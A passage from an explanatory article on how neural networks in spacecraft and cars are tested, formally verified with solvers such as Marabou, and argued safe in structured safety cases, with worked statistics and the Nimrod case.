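Hobbs and colleagues describe the result as a "trust gap", in which operators won't give an autonomous system many chances to fly until it has proved reliable, which it can only do by flying. They propose a sequence of tests in which real parts gradually replace simulated ones.

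| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing | Bad decisions in thousands of situations |
| Detailed simulation | Nothing | Unexpected effects between subsystems |
| Processor test | The flight computer | Late commands and faulty interfaces |
| Hardware test | Also the control board, sensors or motors | Effects that the simulation left out |
| Physical emulation | Robots or a low-friction table that imitate motion in space | Problems with real cameras and noisy measurements |
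| Flight | Everything | Whether the earlier tests were realistic |

At each stage, the network's commands have to affect what happens next in the test. Engineers have often tested flight software on recorded data, which shows that the program runs but not what its commands would cause. If a network turns a satellite slightly too far, only a simulator that responds to the command will show whether the network then corrects the mistake or makes it worse.

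For the small satellite that had to keep its sensor away from the Sun, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. In orbit, the satellite behaved much as it had in the ground tests, usually within five degrees.

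The team reran the ground tests after the flight with the satellite's actual starting position, so that agreement is weaker evidence than a forecast made beforehand would be. The tests were also few. Even ten successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Thousands of successful simulations would give a much lower limit, but only for the situations in the simulator. For example, ispace's simulations did not adequately represent the terrain that led to its lander's loss.

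Vision software needs an extra test, called physical emulation, because simulated images are cleaner than real ones. A robot arm can carry a camera towards a model spacecraft, for example. If one metre in the laboratory represents a kilometre in space, an error of one centimetre represents ten metres, so the software has to cope with a lot of noise. Hobbs and colleagues skipped this stage because their network did not handle perception. For rovers, the equivalent test is a drive on similar ground on Earth, as JPL did with a test rover that covered about 500 metres. Earth's gravity and sand differ from those of Mars, so such a drive tests the terrain labels better than it tests wheel grip.

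Engineers then give a network more control in stages. Early flight experiments have mostly let networks control where a satellite points, because a pointing mistake threatens power or radio contact but is manageable, while a thruster mistake can cause a collision. Guardrails that block unsafe commands let engineers test closer to the limits. A mission could then have a network recommend landing spots while trusted software chooses, and engineers could compare the two afterwards. But there are so few landings that even perfect agreement would be weak statistical evidence of reliability.

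### What a mathematical proof can cover

Tests sample a network's inputs, while formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a given range. Take a network with one neuron that receives a measurement x and calculates

score = max(0, 2x − 1)

A simple network has one neuron, and its score for an input x is 2x − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. The network raises an alarm if the score is above 0.1. Developers want to prove that it always raises the alarm when x is between 0.6 and 0.8, so a solver searches that range for a value with a score of 0.1 or less. If the neuron's output is zero, x must be at most 0.5. If the output is positive, 2x − 1 must be at most 0.1, so x is at most 0.55. Both limits are below 0.6, so the property holds for all the infinitely many values in the range.

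*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) applies the solver Marabou in this way to satellite software. A satellite turns by changing the speed of heavy spinning disks called reaction wheels, and unusual friction can be an early sign that a wheel will fail. Conventional software turns the friction measurements into histograms, which two neural networks then classify. Each network has a single hidden layer of ten neurons and detects one type of fault, C or D. Its output is either "no fault" or one of three levels of urgency.

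The team wanted to prove that a little noise wouldn't change the answer. For each set of measurements they did the following:

- They added noise ten times and calculated the ten resulting histograms.
- They took the lowest and highest value of each bar, which gave a range of possible histograms.
- They asked Marabou, for each of the three other answers, whether any histogram in the range would produce it.

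If Marabou finds such a histogram, it returns the histogram as a counterexample. Otherwise, it has proved that the answer is stable throughout the range. In one counterexample, noise of 0.5% was enough to change the urgency of fault C from level 1 to level 2. This error is mild because the network still reports the fault. Changing the size of the whole signal by more than 2% strongly affected the urgency levels, while losing data made little difference for most classes. Under one kind of strong noise, the networks could miss all of the faults.

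Longuet and colleagues also looked for general conditions that guarantee a particular answer from the network. They found such conditions for three of its four answers about fault C (no fault, level 1 and level 3), but none for level 2 or for any answer about fault D. The conditions for level 1 left out 11% of the real examples.

The proofs apply only to the networks, not to the whole fault detector. Marabou couldn't analyse the conventional software that produces the histograms, so the team estimated its effect from the ten noisy copies. Real noise might produce a histogram outside the range.

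Larger networks are also harder to check. Ten neurons that are each either zero or positive have up to 1,024 combinations to check, while a thousand neurons have up to about 10³⁰¹. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but an object detector is much larger than the reaction-wheel networks. Hobbs and colleagues consider formal methods impractical even for complex spacecraft control, which usually needs much smaller networks than vision does.

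Stability means that a network's answer stays the same under small changes to the input, whether or not the answer is right. Proving stability therefore can't show that a detector recognises pedestrians, however fast the solver is. If a network treats a person in yellow as background, a proof of stability guarantees that it will keep missing her when the image gets slightly brighter. Longuet and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only examples that the networks had already classified correctly.

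A proof that a network still gives the correct answer when an image changes covers only small changes. It may cover every version of the image in which each pixel is up to 1% brighter or darker. If a pedestrian in the image takes half a step, pixels at her outline change from the colour of her coat to the colour of the road, which is far outside that range. Nobody can prove that a network recognises pedestrians in general, because nobody has a definition of "pedestrian" that a solver could check the network against.

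### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers start with a main claim and divide it into smaller ones until test results, proofs or records can support each one. They also state their assumptions so that readers can challenge them.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, has six stages for building the part of a safety case that covers a trained network. Shahbeigi and colleagues apply it to their requirement that a car identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres under listed camera conditions. An argument that the network meets this requirement could look as follows.

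| AMLAS stage | Evidence for the claim | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Define the network's role | At 50 km/h, 50 metres leaves 3.6 seconds, and braking at 7 m/s² takes 14 metres | The car may be going faster |
| Set requirements | A permitted rate of late detections, with limits on position error | The rate may have no link to harm |
| Manage data | Pictures of pedestrians in every listed condition | Nobody thought of yellow clothing |
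| Train the network | Records of design choices and trial results | Good average scores hide particular failures |
| Verify the network | Tests on new data, and proofs where possible | The tests resemble the training data |
| Deploy it in the car | Tests of the whole car, runtime monitors, reports from the road | A sensor or the software changes later |

The rule of three also applies to verification. The invented budget for half-hidden pedestrians allowed one late detection in about 280 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, testers need about 840 independent encounters without a late detection. If each of the 108 combinations of scratches, dirt and other effects of use had to be verified separately, they would need more than 90,000 encounters.

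Zhao and colleagues propose a way to combine such evidence with experience on the road. Suppose the development work makes engineers 90% confident that a fleet's death rate is at most 0.12 per 100 million miles, a tenth of the human rate. The method assumes the worst about the remaining 10%, namely that the true rate is just above 1.2, where miles without a death do least to expose it. After m hundred million such miles, the confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers is

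0.9 × e^(−0.12m) ÷ (0.9 × e^(−0.12m) + 0.1 × e^(−1.2m))

With this approach, the engineers reach 95% confidence after about 69 million miles instead of 250 million. If they should have been only 50% confident at the start, they need 273 million miles. The saving comes entirely from their initial confidence, and there is no standard method for calculating that percentage from training records and laboratory tests. Zhao and colleagues leave several of these links as open problems and say that proofs of stability can't by themselves justify a claim about the safety of a whole system.

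Other critics are more concerned about the people who prepare safety cases than about the mathematics. Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because these people look for evidence that a system is safe and not for ways it could cause harm. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years.
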